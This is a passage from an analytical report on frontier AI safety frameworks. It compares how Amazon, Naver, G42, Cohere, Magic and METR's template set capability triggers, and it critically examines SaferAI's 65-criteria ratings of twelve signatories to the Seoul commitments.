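| No company framework on the public lists (6) | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, TII, Zhipu |

Zhipu is the entry most open to dispute. In November 2026 the company, now called Z.ai, and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI produced *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It adopts red lines for dangers such as biological threats and cyberattacks, so its subject matter is much closer to the Seoul promise than that of Samsung's document. But Tse and colleagues present it as guidance for open-weight developers in general. Unless Z.ai commits to following it for its own models, it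 is better not to count it as the company's framework. A grader who did count it would have five companies in the bottom row.

The Future of Life Institute had already given Z.ai a D- and Mistral an F for safety frameworks in July 2026. The D- doesn't show that Z.ai had published a framework by then, because Alibaba got the same grade and was not on METR's list either.

A company can also have a framework that the public can't see. According to the passages METR quotes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the code must show their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but have to publish a summary only where this is necessary for managing risk. A confidential framework wouldn't fulfil the Seoul promise, which was to publish, but a company that hasn't published a framework may still have one.

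A company in the top row may still have changed its promises. Zhu found that 75% of the changes traced between successive versions weakened or removed a commitment.

If a grader left out Samsung, IBM and Inflection for lacking a frontier model, along with 01.AI, which has stopped training large models, only four non-publishers would remain: MiniMax, Mistral, TII and Zhipu. But a consistent grader would also have to ask whether Cohere, Naver and Magic, which did publish, had frontier models, and removing them would lower the number of publishers too. Applying the exemption only to companies that failed to publish would be misleading.

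### Whether such a company has nothing to publish

The claim that a company without a frontier model has nothing to write about is partly right. Samsung can't report dangerous-capability tests of a frontier model it doesn't have, and it would have to guess at the details of safeguards for one.

Magic's policy is good evidence against the rest of the claim. The start-up wrote much of it for models it had not yet deployed. In the extracts that METR reproduces, Magic names four dangers, including cyberattacks and possibly biological weapons, and roughly describes the capabilities that would call for strong safeguards. It commits to developing detailed tests before it deploys "frontier coding models". It can raise its threshold later only with its board's approval and advice from outside experts.

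Magic's policy has seven of METR's nine common elements, more than NVIDIA's or Naver's. Stelling and colleagues also count Magic among the companies that kept their promise to publish. Both groups therefore accepted a policy whose most demanding duties begin later.

Magic plans to build very advanced AI, so it has more to say than a phone maker. For Samsung, one page might have been enough. It could have stated:

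- which general-purpose models Samsung trains, and how they compare with the best models on a named test
- what result on that test would mean that Samsung was approaching the frontier
- who checks this, and how often
- that if a model reached that point, Samsung would set thresholds for severe risks and test the model against them before release

Such a page would cover the monitoring in Commitment II, outline a process under Commitment IV, and assign responsibility under Commitment VI. Publishing it would partly meet Commitment VII. For Commitment VIII, Samsung could add a sentence on whether anyone outside the company had checked the results. The detailed thresholds and safeguards would still be missing, so a strict grader might record the promise as partly fulfilled, which is a better grade than the tracker gave Samsung.

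The hard part is choosing the result that triggers the full duties. A trigger based on the distance from the best public models would last longer than the fixed scores in METR's template, but somebody would have to recheck it as competitors released new models. A yearly check would probably be enough for Samsung, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon have much more to track and promise to review their whole frameworks at least once a year.

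The page should also cover models the company gets from other developers. In the Seoul text, companies make promises about "their frontier AI models and systems", and a product that runs on another developer's frontier model is arguably such a system. A company selling such a product could name the developer and list the safeguards it relies on the developer to provide. Otherwise, a company could truthfully state that it trains no frontier model without disclosing that it sells access to one.

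Even a one-page statement would have been awkward for Inflection, because the company would have had to say in February 2025 that its models were well behind the best, four months after advertising one as among the world's leading models. If it was unwilling to say that, it would have had to write the longer framework.

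## Amazon, Naver, G42 and Cohere: frameworks that set their own scope

The Seoul text lets each company decide which of its models are frontier models and how much risk is too much. Amazon, Naver, G42 and Cohere used that freedom in very different ways. Amazon promised to run the same tests on every frontier model it builds. Naver set a schedule for its tests. G42 lets a model skip the expensive tests if it scores lower than another company's model that is known to be harmless. Cohere left most of the catastrophic risks out of its framework.

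In early 2025, few people would have called any of the four companies a leading developer, so each had some claim to lighter duties than OpenAI or Anthropic. Whether lighter duties are safe depends largely on the conditions under which they end.

### Absolute and relative triggers

A *trigger* is an event that obliges a company to run a test or add a safeguard. An *absolute trigger* depends only on what the model can do. For example, a company might promise extra safeguards for any model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, regardless of who else has built one. A *relative trigger* depends on how the model compares with others, such as rivals' best models, one outside model that somebody has already tested, or the company's own previous model.

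The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry group, describes "relative capability assessments", in which a developer might check that a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model it has already judged safe to release. The method is attractive because a few automated tests can replace a long and more expensive study with human volunteers.

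Many triggers that look absolute also contain a comparison. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds that most published biology thresholds are slight variations on one idea, that a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, "compared to other available resources". Those resources improve over time, and if they include last year's chatbots, a new model has to be more helpful than those chatbots to count as dangerous, so the threshold rises every year.

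Some companies have closed this gap by setting a fixed baseline. In the extracts METR reproduces, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI.

### Amazon's thresholds for its own models

Amazon tracks three dangers in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and sets one threshold for each:

- **Weapons:** the model could give expert-level, interactive instruction that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
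- **Cyberattacks:** the model could let a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
- **AI research:** the model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

Amazon tests a new frontier model during training and before release, and again before any major update that could make it meaningfully more capable. It does not wait for the model to approach its rivals. Amazon tries to find the most the model can do through a "maximal capability evaluation" that uses automated benchmarks, expert red teams and *uplift studies*, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards and runs a second evaluation to see whether they work.

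The testing team must also report the result to the senior vice-president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Amazon will not release the model until senior leaders have approved the safeguards, but it does not promise to stop developing such a model. Commitment IV of the Seoul text covers halting both development and deployment. METR lists Amazon among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, but not among the eight with conditions for halting development.

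Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks cover only help that goes beyond "other publicly available research or tools". Amazon gives internet search as an example of such a tool but does not say whether other companies' AI models count. If they do, these thresholds have the moving baseline described above.

Amazon's framework covers only models that Amazon develops. The phrase "developed by Amazon" appears in both its statement of purpose and its list of which models must undergo the evaluations. Amazon also sells access to other developers' models, including those of Anthropic and Mistral, through its cloud service Bedrock. The framework sets no test, threshold or condition for hosting these models, although they presumably benefit from the data-centre security described in an appendix. In a report for the OECD, Amazon calls itself both a developer and a deployer of AI, then links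 the framework to its own Nova models.

This is a reasonable division of labour when the developer has a framework, as Anthropic does. It works less well for Mistral, which has published none, so neither Mistral nor Amazon has publicly set a threshold for Mistral's models. Amazon could fix this without testing every hosted model itself by requiring developers of highly capable models to publish a framework before it hosts their models.

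Amazon also never defines "frontier model", though its framework applies only to frontier models. Amazon treated Nova Premier as one and tested it in all three areas, but under the framework it could still decide that a later model is out of scope.

### Naver's quarterly tests and their replacement

Naver (2024), the South Korean search company, published its first framework on June 17, 2024, less than a month after the Seoul summit. It covers two kinds of risk: *loss of control*, which means AI systems severely disempowering humanity, and *misuse*, which includes using AI to develop biochemical weapons.

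For loss of control, the schedule depends on how advanced the system is:

| Level | Evaluation |
|---|---|
| Hyperscale AI | No evaluation cycle |
| Frontier AI, the most capable systems that exist now or will within a few years | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| Future AI | To be decided once its capabilities are clearer |

Naver suggests estimating performance from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The sixfold trigger would rarely matter if performance grew smoothly, because rising sixfold within three months would require growth of about 1,300-fold a year (6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296). The trigger is useful mainly when a company replaces a model with a much larger one between quarterly tests.

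The frontier level is a relative trigger because it depends on what the best systems can do. Naver doesn't specify which level its own models have reached, but elsewhere in the document it describes itself as the third in the world to build a "hyperscale" language model of its kind. Taken literally, that word puts its model in the level with no evaluation cycle. Naver may have used it loosely, since it also wrote that language models should undergo periodic review. A grader therefore could not tell from the framework whether the quarterly tests applied to anything Naver had built.

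Naver's rules on misuse apply at every level and depend on what the system is for. Naver deploys general-purpose systems with a low need for safeguards and then monitors them. If the need is high, it holds the system back until it has added safeguards. It releases special-purpose systems with a low need for safeguards only to authorised users, and does not release those with a high need.

Two years later, Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), dated July 7, switched from assessing models to assessing *services*, such as a shopping assistant. It no longer includes the three-month interval, sixfold trigger, frontier level or loss-of-control category. It considers three groups that a service could harm (users, other members of society and the businesses around the service) and three things to protect (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination).

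How much Naver does to make a service safe before launch depends on the service's field, reach and likely impact. The strictest rules apply to services with a high impact in areas that South Korea's AI Basic Act treats as high-impact, which get an impact assessment before launch and further safety evaluations afterwards. For a service with a narrow use and low impact, Naver takes some precautions suited to the service, then deals with problems as they arise.

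Naver's change makes sense because the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another, and many services now combine several models, some from other companies. Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, said in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) that the challenge had grown from making a single model safe to running services for tens of millions of people. The new framework also covers products that run on another company's model, which Amazon leaves out.

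But a large increase in a model's abilities no longer triggers anything by itself. The framework doesn't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, though either could come under "life and physical safety". Its content is closer to Samsung's document than to Amazon's. A grader who read only this version might reasonably move Naver from the list of companies with a framework on severe risks to the separate note for IBM and Samsung.

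It is unclear whether the 2024 version still applies. Lee calls the new version an update, which suggests that it replaces the 2024 text. However, the copy of the 2024 text on Naver's website lists the AI Safety Center as its manager, and Naver set up that center only in March 2026, so someone has edited the copy since then. Until Naver clarifies this, graders should specify which version they are grading.

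### G42's comparison with other companies' models

G42, the AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi, developed its framework with METR and with SaferAI, which later rated it. The framework covers G42's own models. METR's extracts give its two "Frontier Capability Thresholds":

- **Biological threats:** the model enables somebody with only introductory experience of biology to develop a biological weapon, or helps to design new weapons that could do substantially more damage.
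- **Offensive cybersecurity:** the model automates powerful cyberattacks that could cause critical damage.

It is less clear whether G42 has a threshold for autonomy. Its press release announcing the framework includes "autonomous decision-making risks" among the dangers that have thresholds, but its website lists autonomous operation and manipulation only as possible future additions. METR's extracts support the website's version.

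Before a model reaches a threshold, G42 runs preliminary evaluations using public and in-house benchmarks. If another organisation's model has been found definitively below a threshold, and G42's model does worse than that model on the relevant public benchmarks, G42 presumes its own model is below the threshold too. If these evaluations can't rule out a dangerous capability, G42 studies the model in depth, including through *elicitation*, which means using better prompts, extra training and tools to get the model to do as much as it can. G42 may also test a model in the language it was built for, such as Arabic or Hindi.

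G42's design is the cleverest of the four. It compares G42's model with one that somebody has already shown to be safe, rather than with the leading models. Once the leading models have crossed a threshold, they are not valid comparisons, so being behind them no longer helps G42.

The result determines which of four levels of protection the model needs against both misuse of the deployed product and theft of the model. At level 1, G42 adds no safeguards specific to catastrophic risks and may release the model openly. At level 2, even a determined user should not be able to get reliable advice on weapons from it. At level 4, both kinds of protection must withstand state-backed attackers.

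G42's framework requires the company to restrict a model's deployment if it can't provide the necessary protection against misuse, and to pause further development of the model's capabilities if it can't protect the model from theft. Amazon's framework has no equivalent of the second rule.

G42 also phased in the framework. The first six months were for setting up governance, basic security and definitions of capabilities, the next six for expanding safeguards and red-teaming, and the period after that for improvements. A grader in February 2025 was therefore partly grading a plan. By late 2026 both six-month phases had ended, so the schedule no longer justified leaving that work unfinished.

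### Why Cohere left out catastrophic risks

Cohere sells language models to businesses and built its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (Cohere, 2025) around those customers' concerns. The framework covers malicious use, such as generating malware or child sexual abuse material, and harm from ordinary use, such as insecure code or a summary of job applications that leads to discrimination. It also covers data theft and attacks on Cohere's own systems.

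Other companies set thresholds for dangers such as radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication. Cohere explains why it doesn't:

1. Studies of how likely these capabilities are to arise and cause real harm use immature methods, are not transparent enough, and often lack a clear account of how the harm would happen.
2. Research on biological risk looks mostly at access to information and neglects the other steps needed to cause harm. It also fails to compare language models systematically with other sources of information, such as the internet.
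3. Cohere prefers to concentrate on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

The framework's emphasis on context implies a further reason. Cohere rates malware and child abuse material as unlikely in businesses because employers usually control how staff use their systems. It acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

Cohere's first two points were fair criticisms of much of the research. But weak evidence about a danger should leave a developer unsure how large it is, and Cohere treats it as a reason not to test for the danger. Developers can also supply the missing comparison with the internet. Amazon's uplift studies are designed to do this, although they cost much more than a benchmark. Cohere's only specific criticism is about biology. For nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication, it offers only the general complaint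 that the research is immature.

The argument about business customers has a different problem. Cohere offers private installations in which it has no access to the customer's data or computers, so it has to rely on the customer to monitor use. It also releases some models openly, and a banner on its website describes Command A+ as "available open-source". Anyone who downloads a model can use it without an employer's controls, whatever the licence requires.

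Cohere runs a comprehensive final evaluation when a model is close to launch, and gets independent security testing before major releases. Its "bright line" for an acceptable model is "no significant regressions" from the versions it has already launched, and its chief scientist has the final say. If Cohere finds a regression, it investigates and fixes it before release.

So Cohere decides whether a model needs extra work by comparing it with its own past models, on the risks Cohere has chosen to measure. A new model could be far better at biology than the last one and pass, as long as it was no worse on the existing safety tests. And if Cohere regarded a one-point drop on some test as insignificant, the score could fall ten points over ten releases without any of them failing.

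### What METR's template lets a company put off

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* lets a company defer its heaviest duties as long as its models score below set limits on quick tests and have no special training on chemical or biological data.

Under METR's template, a company's immediate duties are fairly light. It runs the quick tests during development and before release, and publishes the scores with each model. It also estimates how much training compute its models would need to cross the thresholds, so that it can predict when they will. Every three to six months, it discusses the scores and forecasts with an outside auditor.

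METR leaves the limits blank but lists reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%. A cautious company might therefore set its limit at 45% or 50%.

Until a model reaches a limit, the company can put off most of the expensive work: thorough tests for dangerous capabilities, stronger protection against theft, and a *safety case* (a written argument that the next, larger model will not exceed the safeguards in place). Once a model reaches a limit, the responsible team tells the chief executive, the auditor and the rest of the organisation that the full measures apply.

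From then on, the company repeats the thorough tests whenever a model uses at least four times as much effective training compute as the last one tested, and at least every six months. If it can't confirm that its security is adequate within four weeks of starting the tests, it must halt frontier development.

Magic's policy uses a similar trigger. The start-up promised a full system of dangerous-capability tests once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. If a model passes that threshold before the tests are ready, Magic must halt further model development until they are. METR's template gives a score of 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of mid-2024, so the threshold was close to the frontier then, though the comparison is rough because LiveCodeBench adds new problems over time.

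In *Published company policies*, METR describes its sample drafts as "illustrative only" and not as recommendations. It also warns that the template's measures for frontier models may not be adequate for companies building the most advanced ones. A grader therefore shouldn't treat the template as METR's view of what any particular signatory should do.

### A company one year behind

Suppose that in December 2026 a company's best general-purpose model is about as capable as the leading models of December 2025. The company catches up two years later. Its duties would vary widely depending on whose framework it had adopted:

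| Framework | Now, one year behind | After catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Tests for three dangers before release, if the company considers this a frontier model | The same tests, with little doubt that they apply |
| Naver, 2024 | Perhaps no regular tests for loss of control; rules on misuse apply | Tests every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise |
| Naver, 2026 | Precautions that depend on the service | No change unless the services change |
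| G42 | Preliminary tests, then in-depth ones unless the model does worse than an outside model known to be safe | In-depth tests, almost certainly |
| Cohere | A check for regressions before launch | The same check |
| METR's template | Thorough tests, because the model is past the early-2024 limits | The same tests, repeated as models grow |

If a company caught up with the leading AI developers, its obligations would not change under Cohere's framework or Naver's current one, but they could change a great deal under Naver's 2024 framework. They would change little under METR's template, because the company would have crossed the template's limits long before catching up.

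G42's row is the hardest to fill in. The company needs an outside model that outperforms its own but is definitely not dangerous, and by late 2026 it might not find one.

According to METR, OpenAI found that, before it added safeguards, models like deep research (released in February 2025) were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The imaginary company's model is ten months of progress beyond those models. It may still be harmless, for instance if the company removed biology from its training data, but the company can't assume so from its place in the rankings.

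If a model like this reached a threshold, Amazon would withhold it until safeguards were in place, and G42 would raise the level of protection or else restrict deployment or pause development. Cohere would discover the danger only if it happened to show up in tests designed for something else.

### A dangerous model that is no longer new

A trigger that compares a model with today's leaders can miss a dangerous model from a company that trails them. If the leaders reach a dangerous level of capability in year *T*, a company *L* years behind reaches it in year *T* + *L*. An absolute trigger takes effect then, but one that requires the company to be near the frontier takes effect only when *L* shrinks to almost nothing, which may never happen. A company that stayed two years behind would have reached the level of deep research in early 2027 and could go on improving for years without running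 a thorough test.

A serious argument for relative triggers is that one more model adds little danger if people can already get the same help from a better one. Leading companies also use some of this logic. In METR's extracts, Google DeepMind says that its security may be adequate if it matches what others apply to models with similar capabilities or risks.

The argument works only if people can get the same help from the better model. The leaders' models may refuse dangerous requests, and their developers may watch for misuse. Somebody who wants help with a weapon would then prefer a weaker model without these safeguards, so a company that skips them because others are ahead could become the easiest source of help.

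Defenders can partly adapt to what the leading models made possible a year or two earlier. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where companies can patch the flaws that AI finds. It is much less reassuring for biological weapons, because vaccines and hospital capacity take longer to build.

Absolute triggers also have problems, especially when they use general test scores. Once most models pass a fixed score through ordinary progress, the trigger applies to harmless models as well as dangerous ones. For a company like Samsung, thorough testing could cost more than any risk from its phone assistant would justify. A trigger based on a particular dangerous skill stays useful longer than one based on general ability, but the skill is harder to measure.

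G42's method is probably the best compromise among these frameworks, because the comparison takes little work and the level of danger stays fixed. But it depends on the outside model being as safe as its testers thought. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as showing the minimum that a model can do, because better tools and techniques keep appearing. A model that looked safe in 2025 might be more dangerous with the tools of 2026, which would cast doubt on every weaker model that G42 had cleared by comparison with it. G42 could reduce this risk by accepting only comparisons with models tested in the past six months, the interval at which METR's template requires repeat tests.

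## SaferAI's ratings: 65 criteria for twelve unequal firms

Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, which build far more capable models, and Cohere came last. Mistral and Samsung got no score because the researchers scored only companies that they counted as having published a framework.

### How the scores work

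Stelling and colleagues scored each company on 65 criteria, which makes 780 scores in all. They took the criteria from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the ratings. It adapts the way industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking manage risk to advanced AI. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- risk identification: which dangers the company considers and how it looks for new ones
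- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and the thresholds that follow from this
- risk treatment: its safeguards, and how it checks that they work
- risk governance: who makes decisions, who can object and who audits

Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 50% if it covers it moderately well but with important gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher made the initial scores for the first three groups of criteria and another made those for governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The published explanations run to over 100,000 words, or roughly 1,000 per page of the frameworks.

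Each criterion has a weight within its group. In the risk identification group, for example, Cohere scored 10% for covering known risks, 0% for looking for unknown ones and about 8.5% for *risk modelling*, which means working out step by step how a danger could lead to harm. The weights are 40%, 20% and 40%, so Cohere's group score is 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 8.5 = 7.4, or 7% after rounding. That adds slightly less than two points to its overall score.

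The third version of the paper, revised in 2026, gives these scores. Earlier versions have different figures.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
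| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The differences in the middle of the table are too small to mean much. Raising a company's score for covering known risks from 25% to 50% adds 1.25 points to its total, more than the gap between Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree about a difference of that size.

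Some of the documents have also changed since SaferAI rated them. It scored Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading developers' newer frameworks sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear decision-making authority. SaferAI's criteria cover all three, so the firms' ranking may have changed more than their weaknesses have.

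### What G42's third place shows

G42 ranks as high as it does because of its governance score. It would be fifth on the other three groups of criteria alone, behind Meta and Google DeepMind as well as the two leaders. G42's framework sets up a Frontier AI Governance Board of four senior staff, which earned it 90% for having a management risk committee. No other company got more than 25% for this. G42 also got 90% for promising an annual external audit of whether it follows the framework.

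A company can promise these things regardless of what its models can do. For 24 of the 65 criteria, Stelling and colleagues gave the highest score to a company outside the "frontier five" (their term for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). They suggest that the leading developers may have something to learn from the others. Another explanation they offer is that companies with weaker models can publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

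The less flattering explanation fits part of G42's score. G42 got 90%, the same as Anthropic, for its "speak-up culture", which covers how staff can report problems. On SaferAI's scale, 90% means that implementation "appears complete, robust, and mature". But in the passage SaferAI quotes to support the score, G42 says only that reporting channels "will be established".

Google DeepMind, by contrast, lost points for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Penalizing such wording is fair if the purpose is to find out what a company has bound itself to do, but the score is a poor guide to what the company does. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and tests), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They also check only whether a commitment is present, not whether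 it is a good one. A company could set a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model before release and still score well for having a threshold.

Graders who look at more than frameworks rank the firms differently. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind 2.01 points and Meta 1.32.

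G42's third place is therefore decent evidence that its document covers more of what SaferAI looks for than Google DeepMind's does, but it is very weak evidence of which company handles its models more safely.

### SaferAI's part in writing G42's framework

SaferAI helped write the G42 framework that it later scored. Stelling and colleagues rightly disclose this in footnotes to their list of companies and their main results, and again at the top of their summary of G42, but disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest.

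Consulting SaferAI directly helped G42's score on two criteria. G42 got 50%, the joint highest score, for having outsiders validate its risk models, because it had worked with METR and SaferAI to refine its list of dangers. It also got 25% for explaining why it left some dangers out, partly because it named the same two organisations. These two scores add 2.25 points to G42's total. Without them, G42 would have about 22%, still just ahead of Meta. If its score for reporting channels also dropped to 25%, the score OpenAI got in the paper's main discussion, G42 and Meta would be practically level.

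These adjustments don't measure the more important effect, which is that SaferAI's advice may have raised G42's scores a lot, even if every score is correct. SaferAI presumably advised G42 to include what SaferAI thinks a framework should contain, and the criteria reflect the same views.

There is some evidence against outright favouritism. SaferAI gave G42 0% both for naming who is responsible for each risk and for board oversight. Knowing SaferAI's views doesn't guarantee a good score either. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* cites the method SaferAI published for its 2024 ratings, but NVIDIA got only 16%. However, citing a method helps much less than working with the people who wrote it.

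The simplest remedy would have been to ask another organisation to score G42. Failing that, SaferAI could have listed G42 separately from the ranking. Readers can at least check the scores, because the researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each one.

### A score for Cohere and none for Mistral

SaferAI graded Mistral in its first round of ratings, in 2024. According to *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, SaferAI graded six companies, called risk management at Mistral and Meta "very weak" and gave xAI 0 out of 5. It based those grades on all public documents, so a company could get a grade without a framework. Stelling and colleagues then graded only the frameworks. xAI had published one by then and got 16%, while Mistral no longer appeared in the table.

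A company that cared only about its place in SaferAI's table would have done better to publish nothing than to publish a weak framework. Cohere published a framework and scored 8%, with an explanation of its shortcomings on each of the 65 criteria. Mistral, which published none, is mentioned in a footnote, and Samsung is in neither the table nor the footnote.

The selection rule is sensible, though, because all 65 criteria concern what a framework contains. A company without one would get 0% on each. Those scores would add nothing to the statement that it had no framework, and they would imply that SaferAI had examined something.

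However, leaving out the non-publishers makes the signatories look better overall. The median score is 18% for the twelve rated companies, but it would be 10.5% for all twenty signatories if the other eight counted as 0%. Both figures are correct, but only the lower one describes what the Seoul commitments produced. Adding a row for each non-publisher, marked "no framework" rather than 0%, would have made the omission obvious without changing the scores.

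The selection rule also uses a generous standard of compliance. Stelling and colleagues describe the twelve as companies that "fulfilled their commitments to publish safety frameworks". The Midas Project, which assessed the frameworks' contents, had rated Cohere, Meta, Naver and xAI as only partly compliant.

The Future of Life Institute did grade Mistral, giving it 0.33 points in July 2026, the lowest score among nine companies. But it did not grade Cohere, so neither its grades nor SaferAI's ratings cover both companies.

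### Why only the frameworks count

Stelling and colleagues say they ignored other documents partly out of fairness, because some companies publish far more research papers and *model cards* than others, and counting everything could favour the larger ones. Model cards also vary in depth, even within a single company. And a framework is a continuing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but its framework doesn't promise to continue it, so the researchers couldn't tell whether Anthropic still did it.

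This probably helped companies like G42 and Magic, which would struggle to match Google DeepMind's research output. A start-up can write a good framework without a large research department.

But size can still help. Amazon got the highest score for protecting its models from theft, 74%, largely because nearly three pages of its framework describe its security. As one of the world's largest cloud companies, it already had most of those measures. Cohere got 19% and Magic 6%. A small company can promise strong security, but it can't easily describe an infrastructure that it doesn't have. (For a developer that gives its weights away, this part of the score raises a different problem.)

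Under this restriction, a company also gets no credit for thorough tests it hasn't promised to run, but full credit for promising tests it never runs. Stelling and colleagues reply that companies should commit publicly to their safety practices. That is reasonable for a company with a dangerous model, but less persuasive for one whose models are well behind the best, because outsiders have less need to know in advance what it will do.

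### How the criteria fitted Naver, Magic, NVIDIA and Cohere

Naver's 90% for how often it tests its models is the clearest case in which a company's position should have affected its rating. Only Anthropic scored higher. Naver earned the score with the quarterly testing schedule in its 2024 framework, which applies only to frontier systems. Naver never made clear whether it had any. If it had none, it received 90% for a schedule that did not require it to test anything.

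Naver also got 90% for giving its board, or the board's risk management committee, the final decision on risks. The two criteria account for about 3.4 of its 10 points. Its 2026 framework drops the testing schedule, so a new score might well be lower.

Magic's results are closer to what one would expect of a start-up. It tied for the highest score on numerical thresholds, although that was only 25%. METR notes that Magic and xAI rely on numerical benchmarks more than most other companies. Magic did badly on governance, where Stelling and colleagues found no internal audit, no strong protection for staff who speak up and nobody with the job of challenging management. An internal audit department is a lot to ask of a small company, but it is reasonable to expect a way for staff to report problems.

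NVIDIA's large engineering workforce seems to have been an advantage. The company got the highest score for risk culture, 75%, because it makes risk awareness part of engineers' daily work, interviews engineering teams about early signs of danger and holds safety drills. NVIDIA also gives each of its own models a risk score and reviews them more strictly as the score rises. At level 4, the head of the business unit must approve a detailed risk assessment, and at level 5 an independent committee must approve it.

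Cohere shows the difficulty best because serving business customers both raised and lowered its scores. It rates each possible harm by how likely and how severe it would be when businesses use its models, which earned it 75% for prioritising risks, more than any other company. But it also adapts its idea of acceptable risk to each customer, which earned it only 10%. Stelling and colleagues recommended a single limit for all its models. The two criteria don't conflict, since a company can assess risks by context and still set a general limit. The prioritisation criterion is only 0.6% of the total, so Cohere's best result added less than half a percentage point to its overall score.

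Cohere's scores for governance seem more questionable. The chief scientist has the final say on whether a product is safe. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere 10% for assigning responsibility, partly because one person was responsible for all the risks. That could be a weakness at a company the size of Microsoft, but it may be a clear arrangement at a smaller one.

The researchers explain Cohere's scores without discussing how capable its models are. They criticise Cohere for having no process to find new risks from "the frontier model", the same wording they use for G42. Their general method also applies the same criteria and weights to every company, regardless of how capable its models are.

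SaferAI's method doesn't apply proportionality when deciding how much a framework must contain, but a company can earn points by making its own duties rise with its models' capability. G42 got 75% for clear decisions about when to proceed, and the evidence included its rule that a model can skip in-depth tests if it does worse than an outside model known to be safe. Google DeepMind and Amazon lost points for using a single threshold per danger where other companies used several levels.

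### Other ways to earn credit

For some criteria, Stelling and colleagues let a company reach the same goal by a different route and count whichever route scores higher.

SaferAI normally scores a company's security by combining how precisely the company defines its measures (60%) with its evidence that they are sufficient (40%). But if the company scores higher for having outsiders verify the measures, SaferAI uses that score instead. The same rule applies to safeguards against misuse. This could help a small company, which could hire an outside team instead of building its own.

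In practice, no company scored higher on security or misuse by the alternative route of outside checks than by the usual combination of measures and evidence. Cohere got 25% for its security measures and 10% for its evidence, which combine to 19%, but only 10% for outside checks. G42 came closest to benefiting on misuse, with 25% for outside checks against 30% for the usual combination.

Another rule is more relevant to companies without a frontier model. To score well for covering known risks, a framework should include biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. But a company may leave some of these out if it gives a strong justification based on the scientific literature, its own published analysis or validation by named outside experts. The justification must score more than 50% to qualify.

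This is the method's closest equivalent to "not applicable". Samsung, for example, could test its models on biology, have an outside expert confirm that they were far below any dangerous level, and leave biological weapons out. If its case was strong enough, it could score well on this part of the assessment without writing thresholds it didn't expect to need.

Cohere left out a well-known danger on the grounds that the evidence for it was weak, and got 10%. The researchers objected that Cohere cited no studies to support this claim, and they wanted a stronger case for the omission. The low score is reasonable, because Cohere offered no evidence that its own models were harmless.

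 OpenAI got the highest score for justifying exclusions, exactly 50%, so no company qualified by this route either.

### Whether a high bar can be fair to everyone

Stelling and colleagues call their criteria "an aspirational benchmark" and don't claim that any AI company could meet them all today. They chose a high standard because regulators, investors and the public may expect AI companies to provide the same kind of assurance as other dangerous industries, and because a high standard shows how far the companies are from meeting it.

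SaferAI's ratings also show that companies could score much higher by copying one another. A company that copied the best-scoring promise on every criterion would get 51%, almost three times the median. The potential improvement is largest in governance, where copying the best promises would bring a score of 75%, against a median of 20%. It is smallest in risk analysis, where copying would bring 28%, against a median of 17%, perhaps because nobody has good methods to copy yet.

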